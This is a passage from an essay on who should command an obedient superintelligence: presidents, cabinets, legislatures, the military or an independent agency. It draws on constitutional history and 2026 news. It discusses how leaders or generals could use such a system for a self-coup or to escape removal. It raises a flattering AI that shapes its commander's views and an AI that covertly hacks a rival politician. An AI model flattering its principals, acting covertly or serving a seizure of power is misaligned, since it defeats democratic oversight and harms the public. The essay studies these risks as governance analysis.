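Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that *Slaughter* could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Chemerinsky thinks the court may extend that control only to senior officers and leave civil service protections in place. But those protections cover people, so if a superintelligence did a tax inspector's job, the president would gain direct control of that work without another court ruling.

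Rozenshtein's model and DiNapoli's would probably merge into one system that informed the president, learned the president's wishes and carried them out, which would save a lot of time. But the president's wishes depend partly on what the president hears, so the system would be learning preferences that its own briefings had shaped. DiNapoli warns that a flattering model could create an echo chamber at the top of government. An obedient system could still create one, because a president who dislikes bad news can order less of it, and there might be no rival department left to report it.

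### Prime ministers and their cabinets

A prime minister often has more authority in practice than a president, despite having less in law. In Britain, most acts of parliament give powers to the minister in charge of a department, so the prime minister governs largely by choosing and dismissing those ministers. Under collective responsibility, ministers must defend the cabinet's decisions in public or resign, as Robin Cook did over the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

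Hamilton also thought it wise for Britain to have a council that answered for its advice to the king, because nobody could hold the king himself to account. In a republic, he thought, a council would only help the leader avoid blame. Modern cabinet government partly meets that objection, because ministers now make the decisions and the whole cabinet falls if it loses the support of parliament. A prime minister therefore gains little by blaming colleagues for a decision.

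A cabinet can check a prime minister only while the prime minister needs it. In July 2022 dozens of ministers and aides resigned within a few days, and Boris Johnson had to announce his departure because he could not fill their posts. If an obedient superintelligence had been running the departments, he would have needed ministers mainly for their signatures. To keep this check, a country could require the system to take orders in each field only from the minister legally responsible for it.

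British governments also have prerogative powers, such as sending troops abroad, which once belonged to the monarch and which ministers can use without a vote in parliament. David Cameron asked the House of Commons to approve strikes on Syria in 2013 and did not go ahead after losing the vote. Theresa May ordered strikes there in 2018 without asking first. Unless parliament passed a law on military orders to a superintelligence, a government would probably treat them as a use of its prerogative powers.

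### Fixed terms and votes of no confidence

James Callaghan's government fell in 1979 when it lost a vote of no confidence by 311 to 310, which forced an election. Nobody had to prove that he had done anything illegal. The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to remove a president before the end of a four-year term, and it has never done so.

The political scientist Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that fixed terms make democracies fragile. A president who has failed or lost all support stays in office until the term ends, and opponents who can't wait are tempted to break the rules. The president and the legislature can both claim to speak for the voters, and there is no democratic principle for deciding between them. The objection to fixed terms seems stronger when the president commands a superintelligence, because a bad commander could do more damage before leaving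 office.

Several scholars have replied well to Linz. Donald Horowitz objected that Linz relied too much on Latin America, when parliamentary governments had also collapsed across much of post-colonial Africa. Scott Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart pointed out that a prime minister with a disciplined majority can face fewer obstacles than a president whose opponents control the legislature. José Antonio Cheibub accepted that presidential democracies have broken down more often, but attributed this to where they arose, often in countries that had already lived under military rule. If Cheibub is right, we can learn little from the historical record about whether a removable leader is safer.

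All of these leaders also needed other people to carry out their orders. With a superintelligence, a vote of no confidence works only if the system stops obeying the person who lost it. Callaghan stayed on as prime minister for five weeks after losing his vote, until the election. At the slower of the two speeds that Davidson and colleagues consider, each copy of a system would do about three years of human thinking in those five weeks. Germany's rule is better suited to this problem. Its parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote, so command could pass to a named person without a long delay.

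Parliament also has to be sitting to remove a leader. In 2019 Boris Johnson tried to suspend it for five weeks, but it returned after two because the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful. Its members also have to want the leader gone, though many owe the leader their seats. A removable commander is probably still safer, because dismissal can come early and for bad judgment alone. But most of that advantage disappears if the leader controls the credentials that the system recognises, because the leader could then ignore the vote and carry out a self-coup.

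### Whether one commander makes blame clear

Hamilton thought that a single executive protected the public by focusing blame on one person and making misconduct easier to discover. With a superintelligence, these protections would no longer go together, because the commander would be responsible for all of its acts but might have considered almost none of them.

Suppose each of three million employees makes one decision a day, and a superintelligence takes over all of them. A president who spent one minute on each decision, for twelve hours a day, would need more than eleven years to review one day's decisions. Rozenshtein's remedy is to review a sample. If the president looked at twenty random decisions a day, and the system made a serious mistake in one of every ten thousand, it would take 500 days on average for the president to see one, and by then the system would have made about 150,000.

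A superintelligence could do much better than random sampling, because the president could order it to flag every decision the president might regret. But a president who wanted to deny knowledge could give the opposite order. The president could then say that "the system decided", which would be as useful an excuse as being overruled by one's council was in 1788. In some cases the public might not know that the government was involved. O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of an AI that hacks a rival politician without revealing whom it works for.

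A country could hold the leader responsible for everything the system did, whether or not the leader knew about it. Britain once came close to this rule for its ministers. Thomas Dugdale resigned as agriculture minister in 1954 over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down. Soon afterwards the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told parliament that ministers need not defend actions that they had not known about and did not approve of, though they still had to explain what had gone wrong. The rule had proved too harsh even for a department of human beings, where an investigator could find the official who had made the decision and ask why.

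## Command by the legislature

A president would need eleven years to review one day of a superintelligence's decisions. The 535 members of Congress could divide the work and finish in about eight days, which is still too slow to keep up. The case for giving command to a legislature therefore rests on who its members are and how little any of them can do alone.

### The case for the legislature

A presidential election has one winner, and people who voted for another candidate have no one on their side in that office for four years. Most of them still have members on their side in the legislature. If the legislature commanded a superintelligence, the opposition would usually hear of an order before the system carried it out, and could argue against it, propose changes and tell the public. The majority would have to give its reasons publicly, at least when the order was not secret.

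It would also be hard for one person to take over. A member of the House of Representatives who wanted to turn the system against the country would need 217 accomplices there and a majority of the Senate. Many of those people would want the top job themselves. Even Hamilton accepted that large groups are safer in this respect.

Congress has the power to declare war and decide what the government spends, and the Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time. James Madison wrote to Thomas Jefferson in 1798 that the executive is the branch most prone to war, and that the Constitution therefore gave the question of war to the legislature. But Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have since fought in Korea, Kosovo and Libya without its authorisation. Congress could have refused to fund these wars, but the president already had the troops. Command of a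 superintelligence would be a stronger power than control of spending, because the system would do nothing new until the legislature told it to.

The obvious objection is that a majority can also be a tyrant. Jefferson complained that the 173 members of Virginia's legislature could be as oppressive as a single despot. England's Long Parliament is a worse precedent. It took control of the militia from Charles I in 1642 and won a civil war, partly through a committee that directed the armies. It had also made it illegal to dissolve Parliament without Parliament's consent, and its remaining members were still sitting in 1653, when Oliver Cromwell's soldiers threw them out. If the army had been obedient, Parliament would have been safe from Cromwell, but nobody could have made its members face an election. A legislature that commanded a superintelligence would therefore need election dates it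 could not move, and a system that stopped recognising members when their terms ended.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress came closest to directing a secret technology through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. A civilian commission appointed by the president ran the nuclear weapons plants and the reactors.

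The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". Bills on atomic energy went through the committee, which could send them to the floor of both chambers, a power joint committees normally lack. From 1954 the commission needed an authorizing law, which went through the committee, before it could build a new plant, and from 1963 it needed one for its whole budget. Some international agreements could take effect only after they had been before the committee for a fixed number of days.

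The committee used these powers to push the programme forward. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers had recommended against it, but Truman ordered the work in January 1950. The committee backed nuclear submarines, wrote the 1954 law that let private companies own reactors, and in 1957 limited what those companies would have to pay after an accident.

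It also found a serious gap in the command of nuclear weapons. Members who toured NATO bases in Europe in late 1960 saw American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American guard to stop a pilot from taking off with one. The executive had let this arrangement develop and had not fixed it. The members' report helped persuade President Kennedy to fit the weapons with electronic locks that require a code.

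Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged in *Government of the Atom* (1963) that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. But it never commanded the bomb. Only the president could order its use, and for the first few years the committee's members did not know how many bombs the country had.

By the 1970s the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had become an advocate for the industry it oversaw. Its members had built careers on the success of nuclear power, and they gave critics of reactor safety little help. Several of its leaders retired, and other committees wanted to take over its work. The House took away its power over bills in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year. This history suggests that a secret technology should not be handed to a committee of eighteen members who favor it. It also gives some mild support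 to command by the legislature, because Congress took the power back by ordinary votes, without a crisis.

### Forty-five days

Reactors and submarines take years to build, so the committee could usually wait for a vote. A superintelligence would move much faster. Congress acted unusually quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but 45 days passed before President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the powers of police and intelligence agencies.

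Davidson and colleagues consider two speeds. At the faster one, each copy does 300 working days of thought per day. Over 45 days, that adds up to 13,500 working days, or about 37 years of work without a day off (54 years at 250 working days a year). At the slower speed, each copy would do 3.7 years of work without a day off in the same period.

The comparison somewhat overstates the problem. Much of the system's work would still have to wait for events in the outside world, and legislators only have to decide when the plan needs new instructions, not follow the system's every thought.

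The harm from slowness also depends on who is in command. If the president commands and Congress oversees, the 45 days give the president a head start. If Congress commands, nobody else in the government can use the time to get ahead of it, because the system either waits or keeps following its last orders. The dangers are that a foreign enemy may act during the delay and that a bad order may stay in effect. A legislature could deal with the bad order by making it easier to stop the system than to start it, for example by letting a third of the members pause any operation until the next vote. The opposition would probably abuse this power, and a pause during a war might be disastrous, but for most other business it seems worth the annoyance.

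Parliaments can act much faster than Congress. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the British parliament held a special sitting and passed, in one day, a law that let ministers direct how British Steel ran its furnaces. It could do so because the government had drafted the bill, controlled the timetable and had a large majority. A parliament that gave orders to a superintelligence at that pace would mostly be approving the cabinet's proposals, so the prime minister would in effect be the commander.

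### Standing orders and expiry dates

A legislature could compensate for its slowness by giving orders in advance. In the case of the hackers who shut down the ports, a standing order might let the system disable any network that attacks the ports, but require it to ask first if the network shares servers with a hospital. Legislatures are good at writing such orders because they ordinarily write general rules before anyone knows whom the rules will affect.

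A rule can cause trouble when it is applied to a case that nobody foresaw. In September 2001 Congress passed a single 60-word sentence authorising force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks. Presidents of both parties later relied on that sentence to fight the Islamic State, a group that had broken with al-Qaeda and was at war with it. A superintelligence would be better than any government lawyer at finding what a sentence permits. Legislators could tell it to ask whenever the meaning was doubtful, but if they wrote vaguely, it would have to ask constantly.

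Expiry dates limit the damage a badly written authorisation can do. After 1689 the English parliament passed the law on army discipline for only about a year at a time, so the king had to keep summoning parliament if he wanted an army. In Germany today, the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, usually for up to a year. The government may act first only in an emergency, and must bring the troops home if the Bundestag then refuses. Members can accept or reject a deployment but cannot change its terms. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied a deployment against terrorism to a vote of confidence and won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. Several of his supporters disliked the deployment but did not want to bring down their own government.

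Expiry dates limit power less than their advocates hope, because legislators tend to renew expiring powers. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several extensions. Letting a superintelligence's authority lapse would be even harder if hospitals and ports depended on it. Congress could separate the dangerous powers from the routine ones, so that an authority to attack foreign networks could expire without disrupting ambulance services. The periods would have to be short, since even one month would give each copy of the faster system almost 25 years of thought.

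### A small committee and the Constitution

A committee of ten or twenty members could meet within the hour and keep a secret. But it would lose much of what makes a legislature attractive, including the difficulty of conspiring, and giving it command would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

The leading case is *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the country. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House did so. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the statute could not give the House this power. When Congress changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress, both chambers must pass the measure and the president must have the chance to veto it. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the decision would invalidate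 nearly 200 statutory provisions.

Two later cases ruled out most ways around this. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. In 1991 it struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions at Washington's airports. A board of legislators that may not overrule an airport authority almost certainly may not give orders to a system that runs the government.

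Congress could therefore command a superintelligence only by passing laws, and the president could block each order with a veto unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override it. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed the resolutions, the Senate failed to override the vetoes, and the sales went ahead. Giving Congress more direct command would require a constitutional amendment.

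*Chadha* leaves Congress some options. A law may require the executive to report a plan and then wait a set number of days, which gives Congress time to object. Agencies also informally ask committees for permission, because the committees control their budgets. Congress may direct its own staff as it likes, so it could have a superintelligence that investigates, drafts and advises, as long as the system did not enforce anything. The British parliament faces no such limit and could set up a committee to command a superintelligence with an ordinary act.

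### When the majority has no settled wish

Even a legislature with full legal authority may not have a single will for the system to obey. Suppose the hackers' network does share its servers with a hospital in a neutral country. The legislature can order the system to disable the network now (strike), leave it running and trace the people behind it (watch), or ask the neutral country to shut it down (ask). Three blocs of equal size rank these options differently:

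| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members from port cities | Strike | Watch | Ask |
| Members close to the intelligence services | Watch | Ask | Strike |
| Members who favour diplomacy | Ask | Strike | Watch |

Each ranking makes sense. The diplomats, for instance, would rather strike than watch because watching leaves the ports closed. But in paired votes, striking beats watching with the support of the port members and the diplomats, watching beats asking with the support of the port members and the intelligence members, and asking beats striking with the support of the intelligence members and the diplomats. Whatever the legislature orders, two-thirds of its members would rather it had ordered something else.

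The Marquis de Condorcet described these cycles in 1785. Whoever sets the order of votes in such a cycle has a great deal of power. If the chair puts striking against watching first, striking wins and then loses to asking. If the first vote is between watching and asking, watching wins and then loses to striking. A chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three options adopted by keeping that option out of the first vote.

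Judges who are unsure what a law means often ask what Congress intended. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that a body of many people with different aims has no single intention to find. A superintelligence commanded by a legislature would have the same difficulty working out what its commander meant, even if it knew exactly what every member wanted.

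How often such voting cycles occur is disputed. If voters ranked three options at random, a large assembly would have a cycle about 9 percent of the time. Real politicians do not rank at random, and no cycle can occur when they all line up from left to right on one issue. Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), re-examined the best-known historical examples and rejected nearly all of them. Cycles are therefore probably uncommon on simple questions, but a superintelligence would raise questions that mix security, money and diplomacy, where members are less likely to line up this way. A legislature can also set a rule, for instance that the system must follow the text of the last vote and ignore what members say they meant.

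### Congress and AI in 2026

In 2026 Congress struggled to reach any decision on AI. By mid-September it had a bill to require a "kill switch", a proposal to ban superintelligence and a bill for government safety tests, but no votes were scheduled, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Nobody has shown that these three options form a cycle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had united behind a plan. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could police themselves, and Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The one measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections dealt with electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

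Some of the obstruction came from inside Congress. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) explains that several committees have a claim to AI and their leaders compete for control of it. Four bills on the most advanced models stalled in committee. The best-known, the FRONTIER Act, would set up an office of AI security in the Commerce Department, but the chair of the House energy committee said in September that the bill would not advance. Senator Ruben Gallego, who wants a special Senate committee on AI with the power to subpoena executives, said that the two chambers as now organised "cannot match the speed of it".

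In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Despite this support, as of spring 2026 California and New York were the only American jurisdictions that had put enforceable duties on the developers of the most advanced models, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

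Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the party in the Senate. A letter to the candidates from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) says the Senate "is acting too slowly" and suggests a select committee. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026). He also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts that Congress stopped funding in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson promises comprehensive legislation. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

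That last condition makes the record hard to interpret, because Congress might have passed something if the president had wanted it. Congress is therefore not responsible for all of the delay, but the record still counts against legislative command. Van Hollen points out that AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate, and all of them would want a say in what a superintelligence did. His joint committee would be a sensible solution, provided it did not end up like the one on atomic energy.

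### AI for legislators

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI could also strengthen Congress, though they pose their ideas as questions for research. Engineers might design the executive's AI systems to obey subpoenas automatically, send committees updates in real time and report abuses to Congress without waiting for a human whistleblower. A separate AI might audit those systems without revealing secrets. Congress might also have to approve each system for each function before the executive could use it. These measures would help Congress oversee a superintelligence that someone else commands.

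They also suggest that AI tools could help members negotiate and draft laws quickly, with more precise rules. Help with negotiation is more promising than help with drafting, since Congress already had more bills than it could handle in 2026. Each member could have an AI assistant that knew their priorities, and the 535 assistants could look for a compromise overnight. Members would still have to understand the result well enough to defend it, and they would be relying on AI for most of the facts.

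Access to such tools would matter a great deal. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a vote involves several issues at once, a chair who knows everyone's preferences can usually lead a majority to almost any outcome through a series of votes. No human speaker has ever known that much about the members, but a superintelligence might supply that knowledge. If only the leadership controlled it, the Speaker could direct the legislature's decisions without breaking any rules. Every member would need an equally capable assistant outside the leadership's control, at least to warn them where a series of votes was leading.

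## Command by the armed forces

A legislature can vote on orders for a superintelligence, but its members can't guard a data centre or hunt for spies. Whoever held command would probably give that work to the armed forces, and some people might then ask why the armed forces should not also direct the superintelligence.

Hardly anyone argues outright that generals should have final authority over a superintelligence, so the case for military command has to be pieced together, mostly from the arguments of people who want the armed forces or the security services to have more control over AI.

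### The case for the military

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading labs. It concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab and would probably steal or sabotage a superintelligence before an American company could finish it. Armed forces have guards, vetted staff and far more experience than any AI company at protecting things that foreign states want, though they also make mistakes. In August 2007, an American bomber accidentally carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

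The military's record on secrecy is mixed. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project and hid it from Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but Soviet spies worked inside it. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks after he became president. By then, Stalin had been receiving his spies' reports for years. If civilians gave an army command of a superintelligence, the army might withhold information from them and still fail to protect it from foreigners.

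An army also has settled, rehearsed rules for who may give orders, who takes over if a commander dies and how to tell a real order from a forged one. Harris and Harris treat the nuclear chain of command as a useful model because it has to balance security, speed and democratic accountability. They point out that the chain can begin below the president. Eisenhower, for example, authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them no time to reach him. A superintelligence project could likewise let officers make a few narrow decisions on the spot and refer the rest to their superiors.

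Harris and Harris also recognize that this comparison is limited, because a missile crew can choose little more than where to aim and whether to fire, while somebody typing instructions to a superintelligence can ask for anything. Codes and keys would prove that an order came from the right officer, but not whether that officer should be giving it.

Military staffs are used to planning against foreign rivals, unlike health or science ministries. Harris and Harris expect China to learn of any American project from its huge energy use and then try to disrupt it, so whoever ran the project would need to work closely with the intelligence services from the start. Officers also don't stand for election. A president has an obvious reason to use a superintelligence to win the next election, while a general with a fixed posting and a retirement date has less to gain. This may be the best argument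 for military command, but it depends on the general staying out of politics.

In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026), a retired US Army major general, starts from the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. He objects that the Pentagon rents AI from companies that can veto how it fights. He wants models the government can inspect, change and use "without external constraint", possibly with published weights. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also thinks a private company should not set the military's rules, and that it was still unclear in October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models.

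Published weights would be an odd choice for a superintelligence, because anyone with enough computers could run a copy that obeyed them. And Dees wants "elected officials and military leaders" to settle the limits on military AI together. His argument is a good reason to take the veto away from a company, but it doesn't show that a general should have it.

Harris and Harris also do not propose military command. After speaking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, they concluded that if one department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department, with support from the military's Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies. They fear that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. A general in that post would have the same power, and voters would have even less say over who held the post.

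### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to rule

A weak army may fail to protect the state, and a strong one may overthrow it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S. Civil-Military Relations After 9/11* (2011) calls this the central paradox of civil-military relations. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) reports other dangers listed by the political scientist Peter Feaver: an army may drain the country's wealth, resist civilian direction, or drag the country into wars it does not want.

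Imperial Japan shows what can happen when an army has its own line of command. Under the constitution of 1889, the army and navy answered to the emperor, not the cabinet. In September 1931, Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese, and used this as a pretext to seize the region. The cabinet in Tokyo tried to contain the fighting, failed, and fell within three months. After 1936, the war minister had to be a serving officer, so the army could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to name another.

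Pakistan is a closer comparison for a decisive technology. Its prime minister chairs the authority that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but in practice the army runs them. Generals have also ruled the country for more than thirty years in total. No one is known to have stolen a Pakistani weapon, but military protection did not stop A. Q. Khan, who led the uranium enrichment programme, from selling its technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

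Even those armies needed their countries for recruits, taxes and factories. A general with an obedient superintelligence and enough robots to carry out its plans might need very little from anyone.

### Huntington and Feaver

Two theories dominate the debate over how civilians keep control of an army. Samuel Huntington's, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), relies on the officers' own values. He saw officers as professionals, like doctors, who have a special skill (managing violence), set their own entry standards, enforce their own ethics, and have a duty to society. He proposed "objective control", in which civilians leave officers largely free to run operations and officers stay out of politics and policy. A professional officer may argue against a decision but must then carry it out, even if it goes strongly against his military judgment.

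Blankshain describes some doubts about this bargain. The historian Richard Kohn observed that officers can get their way without disobeying, by framing the options, predicting disaster, leaking to the press or carrying out an order so badly that it fails. The strategy scholar Eliot Cohen found that Lincoln and Churchill interfered in military operations with good results. Cohen chose a handful of favourable cases, so his evidence shows only that interference can work.

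Feaver relies on monitoring and punishment instead. He treats civilians as a principal and the army as an agent, which may "work", by doing what the civilians want in the way they want, or "shirk". The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that the more time and money monitoring takes, the less closely civilians are likely to watch. Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers must obey an elected government's bad military decisions even when they know better.

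A simplified version of his reasoning fits in one line. An officer who thinks only of personal advantage will obey when

$$d \times p \times C > G$$

where *d* is the chance that civilians detect disobedience, *p* is the chance that they manage to punish it once they have detected it, *C* is what the punishment costs the officer, and *G* is what the officer gains by disobeying. Suppose *C* is 50 and *G* is 8, on whatever scale the officer uses. If civilians detect 40 percent of disobedience and punish half of what they detect, the expected punishment is 10, and the officer obeys.

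### An army without soldiers

Huntington's safeguard, the professional ethic of officers, would weaken if a superintelligence replaced most of them. That ethic lasts because academies teach it, promotion boards reward it and colleagues shun people who break it. Twenty officers operating the system might have excellent values, but they would have few colleagues to enforce them.

A superintelligence would also remove much of the reason for Huntington's bargain, in which civilians give officers a free hand because officers know more about war. The system would have more expertise than either group, and it would advise whoever commanded it. The line between operations and politics would also be unclear, because a general could order the same system to plan air defences and to write a persuasion campaign aimed at voters.

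In Feaver's terms, a general's disobedience might become easier to detect. An obedient system could record every order and send the record to a civilian minister, provided that the general could not tell it to stop. Punishing disobedience would be much harder, however. Truman could dismiss General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 because everyone under MacArthur then obeyed his replacement. If a superintelligence kept obeying a dismissed general, the president would have to send someone to arrest him, and the general would have the stronger force.

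With the same invented numbers, suppose civilians now detect all disobedience but can punish only one case in ten. The expected punishment falls from 10 to 5, which is less than the 8 the officer gains, so the officer disobeys even knowing that civilians will detect it. Better surveillance of generals is therefore a poor substitute for the power to remove them.

Engineers could try to build the missing safeguard into the machine by training it to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do, but the Pentagon has shown some interest in the opposite. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document in which the department sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was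 the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether or not the clause was in the final contract, the department seems to have asked for it. It may have had ordinary reasons, since an army has little use for a model that refuses to discuss explosives. Still, a department that wants few refusals is unlikely to insist on a system that refuses its commanders.

The most reliable safeguard would be a system that stopped obeying a general upon dismissal, just as it would stop obeying a prime minister who had lost a vote of confidence. The civilian with the power to dismiss the general would then hold final authority, and the general's authority would only be delegated.

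### The contest over the atom, 1945–46

The United States has already argued once about whether soldiers should run a technology this important. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Congress received the May-Johnson bill on atomic energy, which the War Department had drafted. The bill would have set up a part-time commission and an administrator to run the programme from day to day. Serving officers could have sat on the commission or held the administrator's job. Anyone who broke the secrecy rules would have risked ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

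The scientists who had built the bomb disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge had tolerated military control during the war but wanted to exchange their results freely in peacetime, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. These colleagues organised and went to Washington. Their efforts and a procedural manoeuvre by Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill, and Truman withdrew his support.

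Senator Brien McMahon then became chairman of a new special committee and on 20 December introduced a rival bill with a full-time civilian commission. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, objected that the bill had weak security, gave the military too small a part and left the weapons in civilian hands. His side gained ground in February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Vandenberg won an amendment that gave a military board wide powers to review the commission's work, but the public reacted so badly that the senators narrowed it. The House wanted one military representative among the commissioners, but Time magazine reported that the Senate held out for five civilians and the House backed down. Truman signed the McMahon bill on 1 August, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

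The end of the war probably influenced the outcome most, because it removed the best reason for military control. The scientists also had unusual influence because they were famous and the government still needed people like them to run the programme. If a superintelligence did its own research, the government would have no such group to bargain with. Harris and Harris want the chain of command in place before anyone needs it, and this history is a good reason to agree.

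The military kept a good deal of influence. The law required an officer to head the commission's weapons division. It also set up a military liaison committee, which could take a complaint to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take it to the president. According to the President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission held nearly all the bombs under Truman, but the armed forces held nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward. This required no change in the law, because the original act let the president hand weapons over. Within about fifteen years, the military had in practice gained the custody of the bombs that Groves had failed to win for it.

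### Using a superintelligence and commanding it

The armed forces held those bombs but could not use them without the president's authority, given either directly or in advance. President and the Bomb calls this the difference between custody and use. A superintelligence needs a similar distinction. Soldiers could guard its buildings, maintain its computers and give it thousands of orders a day without commanding it, so long as a civilian could overrule them.

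Whether the armed forces command a superintelligence or only use it under civilian command depends on whose orders it follows when military and civilian leaders disagree. Suppose it is tracking the hackers who shut down the ports. A general orders it to attack their network, and the defence minister orders it to wait. If it attacks, the armed forces command it, even if the constitution gives command to civilians.

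Most democracies would want the system to wait for orders from civilian leaders. Germany's constitution gives command of the armed forces to the defence minister in peacetime and to the chancellor if the country is attacked, and both depend on parliament. An American system that obeyed the lawful chain of command would be under the president's command. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party. In all three countries, giving the armed forces full command of the system would break with the existing order.

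The armed forces could still come to command a superintelligence by accident. A minister who approves a hundred military requests a day without reading them has only formal command. The same would be true if civilians had to go through an officer to reach the system, because the officer could decide which of their orders arrived. Harris and Harris suggest that several people should have to approve major decisions independently, and that nobody on the project should consult the system alone once it becomes persuasive enough. Both rules would help most if some of the people approving decisions or consulting the system were civilians with their own access to it.

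### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is setting up a command for robotic warfare, which would mainly handle drones and other unmanned weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026 and promised to "supercharge" an era of "super intelligence", robotics and autonomous systems, Weeks (2026) reports in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*. That language could easily mislead, because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

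A four-star officer would lead the command. American combatant commanders take their orders from the defense secretary and the president, so this would be military use under civilian command. For now, a team called Project Agincourt is planning it. The team's chief executive is Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

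The plan stands out for its request for "service-like authorities", which Vincent (2026) describes in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The American military normally separates preparing for war from fighting it. The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment, and the combatant commands direct the forces in operations. Special Operations Command already does some of both, and Hegseth wants the new command to "fuse procurement with operations". That makes sense for cheap drones, whose designs may be out of date within months. With a superintelligence, it would let one officer choose the system, shape how it was built and then give it orders. No other part of the military would then be well placed to notice if that officer had made the system loyal to them personally.

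The idea came from the Senate as well as the Pentagon. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had included a robot-warfare command under a four-star general in its version of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The start-up money was to come from a separate budget bill that might not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

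An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, which the news site DefenseScoop obtained, sets deadlines for the command. The Pentagon is to discuss the new powers with Congress by 31 December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth's staff accept that creating it requires legislation, but the memo adds that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth could therefore give the planners some of the powers they want while Congress is still deciding whether the command should exist.

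## Command by an independent agency

Presidents, legislators and generals would all gain from a superintelligence that worked for them. Democracies have faced a milder form of this problem in monetary policy, where a government that sets interest rates can create a boom before an election and leave the inflation for afterwards. Many countries have therefore given control of interest rates to a central bank, and ministers cannot instruct its heads or easily dismiss them. A similar agency could command a superintelligence.

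### Why governments gave up control of money

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon set out the standard argument in 1983, building on earlier work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. In a common textbook version, society's loss is

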